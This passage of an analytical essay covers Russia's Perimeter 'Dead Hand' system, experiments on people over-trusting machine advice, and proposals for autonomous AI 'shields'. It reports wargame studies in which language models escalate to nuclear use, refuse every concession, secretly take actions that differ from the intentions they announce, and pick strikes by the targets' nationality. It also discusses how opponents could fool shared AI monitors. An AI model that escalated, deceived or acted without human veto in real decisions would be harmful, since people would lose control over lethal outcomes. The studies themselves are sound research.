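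The witnesses may also have been dating different parts of the system. Korobushin said that by 1977 the rocket forces had developed a way of ordering launches. A retired colonel, Mikhail Timoshenko, put the tests between 1979 and 1982, and Russia's defence ministry says the system entered service in 1986. Hines dates the automatic trigger to the late 1970s, but in the interview he cites, Kataev said only that the missiles were "definitely operational by the early 1980s".

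Lists of the sensors differ slightly, with some including light and others seismic shock, though this could be due to imperfect memory. But russiandefpolicy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a post on a blog about the Russian military, notes that some people think engineers considered sensors but never installed them. Hines concluded that the command rockets were very probably in service, and that the automatic trigger had reached the design stage and possibly a prototype. The semi-automatic system is the best-supported version, but much of that support comes from Yarynich.

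### The argument that it bought time

Yarynich and another source, Zheleznyakov, told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to make war less likely by restraining Soviet leaders who might otherwise launch too early in a crisis. Zheleznyakov said its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads", as quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*.

The argument for Perimeter is that it reduces the pressure on a leader to launch after an unclear warning. He has perhaps ten minutes to decide, and if he waits and the attack is real, he may die without retaliating. With Perimeter switched on, he can wait to find out whether the missiles exist without giving up the chance to retaliate. Thompson told NPR, in an interview published by KPBS, that the system had probably made the world safer on balance. According to Barrett, Blair also thought it could be less dangerous than launching on warning.

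To put this in numbers, let a be the chance that a crisis produces a serious false warning. Let b be the chance that leaders would launch in response without Perimeter, and c the chance that they would do so with it. Let f be the chance that Perimeter itself causes a mistaken launch during the crisis. The system makes a mistaken war less likely if

a(b - c) > f

Suppose a is 10%, b is 5% and c is 1%, all invented figures. Perimeter then prevents a mistaken launch in one crisis out of 250, and is worth having if it causes one less often than that. If leaders have little faith in the system and c is 4%, it prevents a mistaken launch in only one crisis out of 1,000, so it has to cause one less often than that to be worth having.

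The value of b is also in dispute. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders planned to wait for explosions on their own soil anyway, b was already small and Perimeter had little to improve. With b at 0.5%, even a system that leaders trusted completely would prevent a mistaken launch only once in 2,000 crises. But Korobushin said that the rocket forces had based all their calculations on launching before the American warheads landed, which suggests that b was larger.

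### Did the leaders trust it?

There is little sign that they did. Surikov said the basic Soviet position was to strike first if war seemed certain, because well-informed leaders did not believe their communications and missiles could survive an attack and respond effectively. Launching under attack was a poor second choice. Kalashnikov said in 1993 that the improvements made since his calculation had still not been enough.

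These men were judging the control system as a whole and may have known little about Perimeter. But if they knew little, that is also a problem for the argument, because leaders can be reassured only by a system they know about and understand. Danilevich recalled that in 1972 officers briefed Leonid Brezhnev on a simulated American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens, then asked him to press a button to retaliate. Brezhnev went pale and repeatedly asked his defence minister whether it was really an exercise. By Danilevich's account, the political leaders took part in no further nuclear exercises up to 1990. If so, they had never rehearsed the choice that Perimeter was supposed to make easier.

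Danilevich thought other measures had made such a system unnecessary. Submarines and mobile missiles were hard to destroy, and several separate command centres could pass on the order to launch. These measures also let leaders wait without any risk of a false trigger. However, someone still has to give the order, and Perimeter was useful mainly if nobody was left to do so.

### How it could fire by mistake

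In Barrett's fault tree, a mistaken launch by Perimeter requires four conditions to hold together. The system must exist in working order, Russian leaders must switch it on because they believe there is a crisis, the system must register false signs of an American attack, and the operator must let the launch go ahead.

The third condition requires what looks like a nuclear explosion near Moscow and, at about the same time, the loss of the bunker's links to the leadership. An exploding meteoroid could be mistaken for a nuclear explosion. In October 1990, American satellites detected an explosion over the Pacific that looked as if it might be nuclear, and it took months to establish that it was an asteroid. A fault, a cyberattack or criminal activity could cut the bunker's links.

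A meteoroid is unlikely to trigger Perimeter. About eight explode in the atmosphere each year with the force of at least 1,000 tons of TNT. The area within 100 kilometres of Moscow is about one part in 16,000 of the Earth's surface, so such an explosion should happen there about once in 2,000 years. The chance of one during a 30-day crisis is about one in 25,000, and communications would also have to fail.

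A nuclear weapon detonated by someone other than the United States would be much more dangerous, because a single bomb could meet both conditions. Barrett imagines terrorists setting one off near Washington and another near Moscow two minutes later, during a crisis between Russia and NATO. The second explosion sets off the sensors and cuts the lines to headquarters. The officer in the bunker has felt the blast and has an hour to launch, but knows nothing about the bomb in Washington. All his readings are correct, but he would be wrong to conclude from them that the United States had attacked. An attack by a third country such as China could cause the same mistake.

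Requiring two signs of an attack is therefore a much weaker safeguard than it seems. If the communication links fail for unrelated reasons one hour in 1,000, requiring their loss as the second sign blocks nearly all false alarms from meteoroids, but it might block almost none from a real bomb near Moscow, which could also cut the links.

Perimeter could also turn a small nuclear war into a total one. Korobushin said that American exercises in the mid-1980s had included three to five nuclear strikes on Soviet territory, meant to show resolve. Soviet officials publicly threatened a full response to even one nuclear weapon, but Danilevich admitted that "we would have gathered together to discuss what to do". If such a strike had cut off the General Staff while Perimeter was on, there would have been no discussion, and the officers in the bunker could not have made a limited response.

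When the interviewer asked Korobushin about accidental triggering by an earthquake, he replied that the system was off except in a crisis. This is a strong protection against random events, because a system switched on for 30 days in ten years is exposed to them less than 1% of the time. It does not protect against events that a crisis makes more likely, such as cyberattacks, overloaded communications and strikes by other countries. Barrett suggests that the United States should consider not developing electromagnetic weapons that seem aimed at Russian command systems, because a sudden loss of communications could look to the crew in the bunker like the start of an attack.

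### Would the officers refuse?

If a false alarm reached the bunker, the duty officers would decide whether to launch. Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do if he were alone there, and he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." The officer would have a checklist, years of training in following checklists, and every reason to believe that his family and country were gone.

Three officers might be a better check than one, but this depends on how many refusals it takes to block a launch, and the rules are not public. Suppose each officer has a 20% chance of refusing to launch on a false alarm, and their choices are independent. The chance of blocking the launch is 49% if one refusal is enough, 10% if it takes two, and under 1% if it takes all three. In practice their choices would not be independent, because they would have the same training and see the same few indicators.

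Ryabikhin writes that the designers of Russia's missile-warning system had planned to let operators assess the satellites' pictures alongside the automatic channel, but later removed this option. They argued that highly qualified professionals had developed and tested the algorithm, whereas an operator was less well trained and could be swayed by emotion. If Perimeter's designers thought the same way, they may have wanted its officers mainly to carry out a procedure.

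An officer who stopped to think would find little reason to launch, even in a real attack. The threshold for firing depends partly on L_M, the harm of a miss, which is normally the damage the incoming weapon does if it gets through. Perimeter cannot prevent that damage because it operates only after the attack has happened. Retaliating would kill tens of millions more people without saving those already hit. Danilevich said that by the 1980s the General Staff had concluded that the Soviet Union "would be destroyed by our own strike". If so, L_M is close to zero or even negative, and an officer who counts only lives should refuse to launch, however certain he is that the attack is real.

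The system is therefore useful only before a war, because its effect depends on what leaders on either side expect the officers to do. The officers can catch a false alarm only if they are free not to launch, but the threat of retaliation is weaker if leaders know the officers might refuse. The semi-automatic system was a compromise between a reliable threat and a reliable human check, and even Yarynich could not estimate how much of each it kept.

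### A deterrent that nobody announced

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, much like the doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which fails in its purpose because the Soviets don't tell anyone about it in time. Neither George Shultz, the American secretary of state when Perimeter came into service, nor Yuli Kvitsinsky, the chief Soviet arms negotiator, knew about it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009). When Blair revealed the system in 1993, some American intelligence analysts thought it unlikely but possible that it existed, according to the Roanoke Times (1993).

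Perimeter cannot have done much to deter the United States in the 1980s, because American leaders had not heard of it. This makes it hard to believe a Russian news agency's claim that the command rockets were among the most important factors deterring an American attack. American leaders did have other reasons to expect retaliation, such as the Soviet missile submarines.

Thompson gives three explanations for the secrecy: the Soviet military was secretive by habit, the Americans might have found a way to disable or trick the system if they had known how it worked, and its intended audience was Soviet. The third explanation fits the argument that Perimeter was built to restrain Soviet generals, who could know about it even if the Americans did not. But it is also convenient for people defending their own work, and the first two would be enough to explain the secrecy.

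Secrecy also made accidents more likely. American planners who were unaware of Perimeter could not have known that cutting Moscow's communications during a crisis might remove one of the last barriers to a nuclear launch. Full disclosure would have helped an attacker disable the system, but the Soviet government could have announced that Perimeter existed and told the United States what to avoid doing, without revealing the bunker's location.

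### Is it still in service?

Timoshenko wrote that Russia took the system off duty in June 1995, at American insistence, as part of an arms control treaty. Statements since then by people in a better position to know contradict this, or at least suggest that Russia later put it back into service. In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the rocket forces, said in a newspaper interview that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. In November 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of the rocket forces' main staff, said it was working and had been improved. He also pointed out that its main limit is that it can launch only the missiles that survive the first strike.

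In November 2020 Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading the nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today", according to The Moscow Times (2020), but he did not publicly describe how Perimeter worked. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who announced the next day that he was repositioning two nuclear submarines. Medvedev's remark shows that Russian officials now find it useful to remind people of a system their predecessors kept secret, but it was a taunt and is not evidence about the system's condition.

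Ryabikhin mentions unconfirmed reports that Perimeter's central software uses artificial intelligence. No official has described such software, and a system that checks a few sensors and telephone lines would not need AI. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) reported Thompson's view that the system was on lower alert than during the Cold War. That report predates the wars in Ukraine, and no public evidence establishes whether anyone has switched the system on since.

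### The proposal for an American version

In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, argued in the online journal War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own Dead Hand. They wrote that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give orders. They suggested an AI system that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance.

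Perimeter gives leaders more time because it waits for nuclear explosions and then for silence from the leadership. A system built to keep up with a fast attack, by contrast, might have to act while the missiles were still in the air, on the kind of evidence that was wrong in 1979, 1980 and 1983. It would speed up launching on warning, whereas the best argument for Perimeter is that it makes launching on warning unnecessary.

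Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's centre for artificial intelligence, rejected the proposal for an American Dead Hand within weeks. He strongly supported military AI but made an exception for nuclear command and control. Luke O'Brien replied in the same journal that the United States should continue to rule out such a system.

Lowther and McGiffin were right that a president might have only a few minutes to decide if missiles came from a submarine near the coast. But the United States keeps missile submarines at sea that a first strike is unlikely to destroy, so it can retaliate hours later if an order can reach them. Better communications and a clear line of succession are therefore more useful than a faster decision. An AI system would also have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, only simulations and false alarms.

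### Promises of human control

Several governments have since committed to keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control over the actions critical to a decision to use them. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should control that decision, the first such joint statement by the United States and China. A U.S. defence law signed the following month made it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

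In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command systems. More than 100 countries voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Russia, which has the best-known automated system, also did not join the 2022 or 2024 statements, so it has made the weakest commitment.

These promises would rule out the fully automatic design that Surikov worked on, but they might not rule out the semi-automatic system. A leader switches that system on and an officer decides whether to launch, so a government could say that people control both decisions. To exclude a bunker crew that merely follows a checklist, an agreement would have to specify what the crew must know before launching, how long they have to find it out, and whether they are free to refuse. None of the statements does this. Inspectors could not easily verify such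 terms, because the two designs may differ by only a few lines of software or a single switch in a bunker that no foreigner has seen.

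## Experiments on people checking machines and on AI deciding alone

Researchers can't test Perimeter's duty officers with a false alarm, and historians know about many of the other crews only because something went wrong. In an experiment, researchers can count every decision, including the correct ones that would never have made the news. Some recent experiments measure how people respond to a machine's advice. Others put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the role of a national leader during a crisis.

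### Identifying aircraft with advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of military aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these, after answering, they received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so the "AI" was only a label.

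Participants changed 23% of the answers on which they received advice. With AI advice, the rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot judge it about right.

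The differences are small, and the figure for the most knowledgeable rests on few people. The measure also counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it mixes over-trust with justified trust. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and taking advice is sensible when guessing. A further analysis found that, among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made by those who knew little about AI corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew a lot.

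### Cadets and civilians

A later experiment measures over-trust more directly. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. To isolate over-trust, they looked at the easier rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong but participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

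The cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3% of these rounds and the civilians in 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex and other differences. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, do not overlap.

These figures leave out people who were wrong from the start and whom the bad advice merely confirmed. They didn't catch the machine's error either. Write a for the share of first answers that were right, and s for the share of bad-advice rounds in which someone gave up a right answer. The catch rate is then roughly

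h = a - s

The study does not report a for these rounds, but the practice scores give a rough idea.

| | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right, from practice rounds (a) | 77% | 52% |
| Gave up a right answer to follow bad advice (s) | 8% | 18% |
| Estimated catch rate (h) | 69% | 34% |

Both catch rates are probably too high, because participants had no time limit in practice and could see the whole aircraft. But the estimate suggests that skill at the task matters at least as much as attitude to the machine. The civilians would have caught about 50% of the errors if they had had the cadets' skill but kept their own readiness to defer to the machine, and about 46% if they had had the cadets' resistance to bad advice but kept their own skill.

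In the earlier example, a human check with a 69% catch rate would be worthwhile if it caused no more than one in 87 real threats to be missed. With a 34% catch rate, the limit would be one in 176.

It is unclear why the cadets did better. The researchers suggest military training and education about AI as reasons. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for knowledge of AI, which did not predict who followed bad advice. This fits poorly with the theory in the first experiment. The cadets had also volunteered, received a little course credit, and done the task three years after the civilians. Any of these differences could have made them more careful.

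The cadets followed advice nearly twice as often when the researchers described its source as thoroughly tested, and it made little difference whether that source was a person or an AI. The young civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The cadets' habit of relying more on tested advisers would help a real crew only if the crew's training covered the test results, and Patriot crews' training did not.

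### The evidence on under-trust

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that under-trust was far more common than over-trust in both groups. They probably miscounted. The percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, but the advice would have been correct in only about half of those rounds, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes people who kept a right answer after the advice confirmed it.

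So the experiment provides good evidence about over-trust but little about under-trust. It also can't be used to estimate the review loss, because that would require separating cases where participants wrongly overruled a warning of an enemy from cases where they wrongly overruled a report of a friend.

The paper gives the Vincennes as a historical example of under-trust, but wrongly states that the crew rejected Aegis's identification of an airliner. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so it had made no such identification.

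### Time pressure, training and explanations

In the harder rounds of the first experiment, participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often. This is weak evidence about time pressure, because those rounds had a shorter time limit and also hid more of the aircraft. People may have relied on the advice because they were rushed or because they could not see the aircraft clearly. A better test would show the same picture for different lengths of time.

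The experiments also did not reproduce the boredom that Hawley observed in Patriot crews. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the survey, while an operator may watch a nearly faultless system for months. According to a review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. The advice in the experiments was wrong about half the time, so real operators may well catch a smaller share of errors than the cadets did.

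A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, also cited in the West Point study, found that the most effective designs get people to verify the machine's output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation may persuade someone without giving them any new evidence. If a crew reads why the software labelled a track as a missile, it is still relying on the software. It may learn something new by phoning the next battery.

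In some tasks, human involvement makes things worse. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who are told to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the computer sets the angle more reliably and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn argues from this that merely having a person in the loop creates a false sense of security. The example is convincing for launches, which happen many times under similar conditions, but it is a weaker guide to air defence, where an enemy tries to look harmless and the next contact may be unlike any the designers tested.

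### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also tested AI that makes the decisions itself. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reported wargames in which all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a similar experiment with newer models and more elaborate rules. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, each between the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention, and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each nuclear action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally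 escalating by one to three steps, and only the player who took it knew that the escalation was unintended.

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, usually against military targets on the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the available concessions, which ranged from minor ones to surrender.

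Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, it used nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other two models. In games that ended at a fixed turn, it used them every time and won three quarters of its games against those models. A test without deadlines would have made it look far more restrained than it was. Payne suggests that training on human feedback had made the model reluctant to escalate but that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this, though he accepts that he cannot prove it without access to the training. He also wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

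These deadlines set the turn on which the result became final. They did not limit how long a model could think, whereas a Phalanx gun or a Patriot crew has only seconds to respond. The games therefore test how models act when they are about to lose, but they are weak evidence of how well models judge a threat in a hurry.

The scoring also favoured aggression. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap. Write x for one side's level of escalation, y for the other's, and k for a constant. Apart from some special rules for nuclear actions,

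territory gained = k(x - y)

A higher x brings more territory whatever the other side does. The only reasons to stop are damage to one's own forces and the risk of all-out war, and a player who gains enough territory wins outright. Real leaders sometimes gain by escalating, but they can also lose allies, trade or office. These rules may partly explain both the models' restraint short of all-out war and their refusal to make any concession.

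### What changes the result

The rules clearly affected the outcome in a smaller set of games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players could write their own moves and set their own aims. They avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war and carried out no demonstrations. But when Red was instructed to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

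League and Dawson suggest that models escalate because of a game's objectives rather than a general tendency to do so. Others blame the training data, which contain a great deal of Cold War writing about threats and little about backing down. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is correct. Both could be right, because a model might escalate only when told to win and do so in ways it learned from that writing.

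*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, used multiple-choice questions instead of games. It put about 9,500 prompts to eight models, five times each. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

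| Study | What the AI could do | Objective | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Choose from 30 actions, over many turns | Gain territory | In 95% of games |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | Write its own moves | Its own choice | None except demonstrations |
| League and Dawson, third version | Write its own moves | For Red, settle the dispute on its terms | Yes |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five answers, once | Recommend a course of action | In under 2% of answers |

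The gap between 95% and 2% is smaller than it looks, because the 95% counts games and the 2% counts single answers. An average game in the tournament had about 31 decisions. If models used nuclear weapons in 2% of decisions, independently each time, 47% of games would include at least one use. Reaching 95% would take a rate of about 9% per decision. The rest of the gap must come from the models, the rules or the way a crisis builds up over many turns. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and used nuclear weapons in 64% of its games but under 2% of its answers, so the choice of models cannot be the whole explanation.

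The models' answers to the benchmark were also unstable. When asked the same crisis question five times, with the options in a different order, models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, they chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. Some of this variation comes from a setting that makes a model's output partly random. Engineers could turn it down to make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use the most often.

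Models' answers depended more on which country they were advising than on added sentences about a threat to that country's survival and a possible nuclear strike. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The added sentences raised the rate by at most eight percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be reasonable because their nuclear policies differ, and the researchers did not treat it as bias.

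### AI compared with experts

None of these studies shows whether AI is better than trained people at telling a threat from a harmless contact in a few seconds. The aircraft experiments used no real AI, and the benchmark had no human answers for comparison.

The nearest comparison is a 2024 wargame by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which compared how language models and national-security experts responded to a crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. But the organizers described the situation to the players, who then had to choose a response. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg failed at an earlier step, when they had to identify what was approaching the ship.

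A direct test would give an AI and experienced operators the same recorded radar tracks, the same time limit and the same mix of threats and harmless aircraft, and count false engagements and misses separately. Showing with 95% confidence that an operator or an AI makes fewer than one false engagement in 20,500 harmless contacts, roughly Patriot's rate per friendly sortie in 2003, would take about 61,000 harmless contacts without an error, whereas the cadets made 2,360 identifications in total. Software could process 61,000 recorded tracks much more easily than a crew could, so the AI's error rate would probably be known long before the humans'.

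### Safe participants, invented payoffs and short-lived models

A cadet who misidentifies an aircraft in a survey is in no danger, while the captain of the Vincennes thought his ship might be hit within a minute. Fear might make people check more carefully, or it might make them see what they expect, as investigators thought had happened on the Vincennes. Researchers cannot tell from surveys which effect is stronger, and they could not ethically recreate the danger. Exercises with real crews, unexpected faults and long quiet periods would come closer to real conditions.

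The simulated leaders have no lives to protect, and the designer sets their payoffs. This matters less if the aim is to find failures. Developers learn something worth investigating if a model breaks its own declared limits in a game, but they learn much less if it behaves well, because a different deadline or instruction might change the result. Matlin (2026) similarly argues in *Position* that wargames can serve as stress tests but cannot establish that a model is safe enough to advise on a real crisis.

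The results also go out of date quickly. Payne's tournament, published in February 2026, used Claude Sonnet 4. By November, Fitoussi (2026) was informally testing Claude Sonnet 5.5 in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*. In one scenario, the model had to decide whether to order a strike that would save 1,000 of its own civilians but kill 1,000 of the enemy's. It ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company and generation, did not show this pattern. A government that relied on such a test would therefore have to repeat it for each model it used and after every update.

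## What carries over to an AI shield

### Proposals since 1986

The wargames tested AI as a leader or adviser in a crisis between states. Most proposals for an AI shield would instead have AI watch for dangerous acts by anyone and stop them early. The engineer Eric Drexler described the idea in *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book on nanotechnology. He used the term "active shield" for "any automated or semiautomated system designed to protect without threatening".

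Drexler mainly feared microscopic machines that copy themselves, which a shield would attack much as an immune system attacks germs. But his clearest example was a defence in space that would fire only at a massive flight of missiles, so that its owner could not use it for a first strike or a blockade. No general would command it from day to day, and it would obstruct attackers from either side.

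Drexler's shield would deliberately keep people out of the loop. Patriot and Aegis crews can veto a shot to protect the innocent, but Drexler wanted to take control away from the shield's owner to reassure the enemy. Such a simple rule would seldom misfire, but false data could still trigger it. In 1979, test data on NORAD's screens showed more than 200 missiles, and a shield connected to those screens might have fired into empty space. This would usually do no harm, but in 2003 a Patriot interceptor launched at a missile that did not exist killed Nathan White.

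The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a shield against individuals in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The hypothesis is that some future technology will make mass destruction so easy that civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless governments become far better at preventing it. In one scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and relays anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who decides how to respond. The officer can ask for an explanation, send an inspector or a drone, or have the wearer arrested after repeated warnings. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and says almost nothing about the downsides of such policing because they are already well known.

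Later proposals try to make monitoring safer. Foresight Institute's *7. DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS* describes a shield with many parts that monitor one another, so that the rest can overpower any part that goes wrong. Its sensors would encrypt their data and reveal it only if someone met criteria agreed in advance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests using AI monitors and wiping their memories. Wiping them would protect privacy but could also erase the evidence investigators need after a mistake, such as the Aegis tapes that showed Flight 655 was climbing.

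*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) would give the machine the most freedom. It argues that only defensive AI acting within milliseconds can stop attacks by other AI, and that this AI should be able to quarantine systems, feed attackers false data and launch "counter-offensive operations". The need for speed is a much better argument for quarantine, which stops an intruder from spreading, than for counter-attack, which may hit a hospital computer that the intruder has taken over.

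### Actions that someone can undo

A Patriot battery can fire or hold fire. An AI shield could have a wider range of actions, some of them mild:

| Action | Time needed to undo it | What the owner may lose anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a payment or an order | Minutes | Time |
| Cut a computer or laboratory machine off from its network | Minutes to hours | Work in progress |
| Cancel an order or close an account | Days to weeks | A project |
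| Disable or destroy equipment | Months, if ever | The equipment and whatever depended on it |

These times depend on the target. Cutting off an office laptop is easy to undo, but cutting off the computer that controls the airflow in a high-security disease laboratory might not be. Whoever grants neutralization authority therefore has to specify targets as well as actions.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score human control of such systems. The score is a weighted average of five ratings, each from 0 to 1: how well the operator understands the system, can predict it, can override it and can audit it afterwards, and how much time the operator has to intervene. The time rating ranges from 0, if an action becomes irreversible as soon as it becomes visible, to 1, if hours pass in between.

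Time to intervene has a weight of only 0.10, so a system that allowed none but got full marks on everything else would score 0.90. That is above the pass mark of 0.875 that the paper derives for targets that are 85% likely to be civilian. The paper therefore requires a check on each rating as well as the average. That check is essential because an operator can't use an override button without time to press it.

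### Threats that look like ordinary work

Phalanx searches for fast objects closing on the ship, and few harmless things fit that description. A dangerous research project may have no such signature. As the Foresight Institute points out, hardly anyone has a private reason to handle uranium or do anything resembling a nuclear test, so monitoring for nuclear weapons intrudes little on ordinary life. In biotechnology, the processes that distinguish dangerous from benign work are extremely small, and the equipment is general-purpose. Sometimes the only difference is how the researchers intend to use the result, which no sensor can detect.

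Drexler made a similar point against banning nanotechnology. He wrote that modern biochemistry leads to it in small steps and that "No line defines a natural stopping point." He took this as a reason to build shields. But a shield needs a line too, because its software needs a rule for what to stop, and that line could be set without the debate that diplomats would have to hold when negotiating a ban.

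Harmless activity would also outnumber threats by far more than it did in Iraq, where Brookings cites 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy one. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction even if certain to be caught. Patriot hit one in 20,500 friendly sorties. If a shield wrongly flagged people at that rate, and one person in a million was a real threat, it would raise about 49 false alarms for every real threat. It would also have more chances to make mistakes, because it would watch each person all year rather than for a single flight.

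The shield's operators would also find it harder to learn from mistakes. When Patriot shot down a Tornado, the Army soon knew that the target had been a friendly jet. If a shield stops a research project early, nobody may ever find out whether the project would have produced a weapon, so the operators could not count how many of their interventions were false engagements.

### Opponents who study the shield

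In the accidents with Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx, no enemy is known to have caused the error on purpose. But in 1991 a Phalanx gun fired at chaff that a friendly battleship had released, and an enemy could have released the same chaff to draw its fire. An enemy facing an AI shield would have time to look for such tricks.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines active shields as a way for the United States to promise not to strike first. The weapons would stay locked until the country came under attack. An adversary might try to hide an attack to keep them locked, or the owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock them. The possibility of a faked attack undermines Drexler's plan, since taking away the generals' controls does little if they can still feed the sensors false data.

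Patell and Guest think software that enforces narrower limits would be harder to fool. One such limit is geofencing, which disables a weapon outside a set area, so the software has to work out only where it is, not who started the war. By the same reasoning, a shield would be harder to fool if it enforced simple rules, such as a ban on orders from unregistered laboratories. But plotters could register a laboratory, and catching them would take the kind of judgment that is easier to fool.

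Opponents might also provoke false engagements. Someone could send a suspicious order in a rival laboratory's name so that the shield acts against that laboratory. If the shield could destroy equipment, the impersonator could use it to destroy the rival's. A flood of decoys could wear out the reviewers, or push the operators into making the shield less sensitive before a real attack.

Ordinary tests are a poor measure of this risk. Suppose a shield misjudges one in a million randomly chosen harmless cases. An opponent with a copy of the software could search privately for a case that fools it, then send that case 1,000 times. The Foresight Institute's design, in which parts check one another, would help if the parts worked differently. If they all ran on the same AI model, one trick might fool them all, much as shared interference fooled neighbouring Patriot batteries.

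### Shields that react to each other

An early objection to active shields, on the website Nanotechnology Now, was that handing verification and launch to a program for the sake of speed would expose people to computer error and "malevolent intent". Two or more shields could also escalate against each other, even if each one works as its builders intended. One shield may classify another's defensive action as an attack and respond, which may trigger a further response. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about autonomous weapons, calls this a "flash war", after the flash crashes that automated trading can cause in markets.

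Whether such an exchange grows depends on how many new actions each action provokes. Call this number g. After n rounds, one initial action has led to

g^n actions in the latest round

If g is 1.2 and a round takes one second, there are about 56,000 actions in the sixtieth second, before a person has had much chance to understand what is happening. If g is 0.8, the exchange dies out after about five actions in total. In a real conflict g would vary, but whether it is slightly above or slightly below one matters a great deal.

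*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious. Interacting automated systems may leave defenders less time to understand a cyber incident before its effects spread, but whether automation helps or hurts overall depends on both sides' abilities and on how engineers build the systems. Letting a shield act automatically only on its owner's machines would clearly keep g low, because a company that isolates its own infected computers, rather than counter-attacking, gives a rival's shield little to respond to. American policy on local defence limits weapons such as Phalanx for a similar reason.

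Markets also use automatic pauses as a safeguard. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, share prices began to recover after an exchange's software paused trading in one futures contract for five seconds. Rival governments could agree on similar pauses for their shields. But a trading pause works because every trader has to stop, and an attacker who had started the exchange of fire on purpose would carry on.

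### More context and more time
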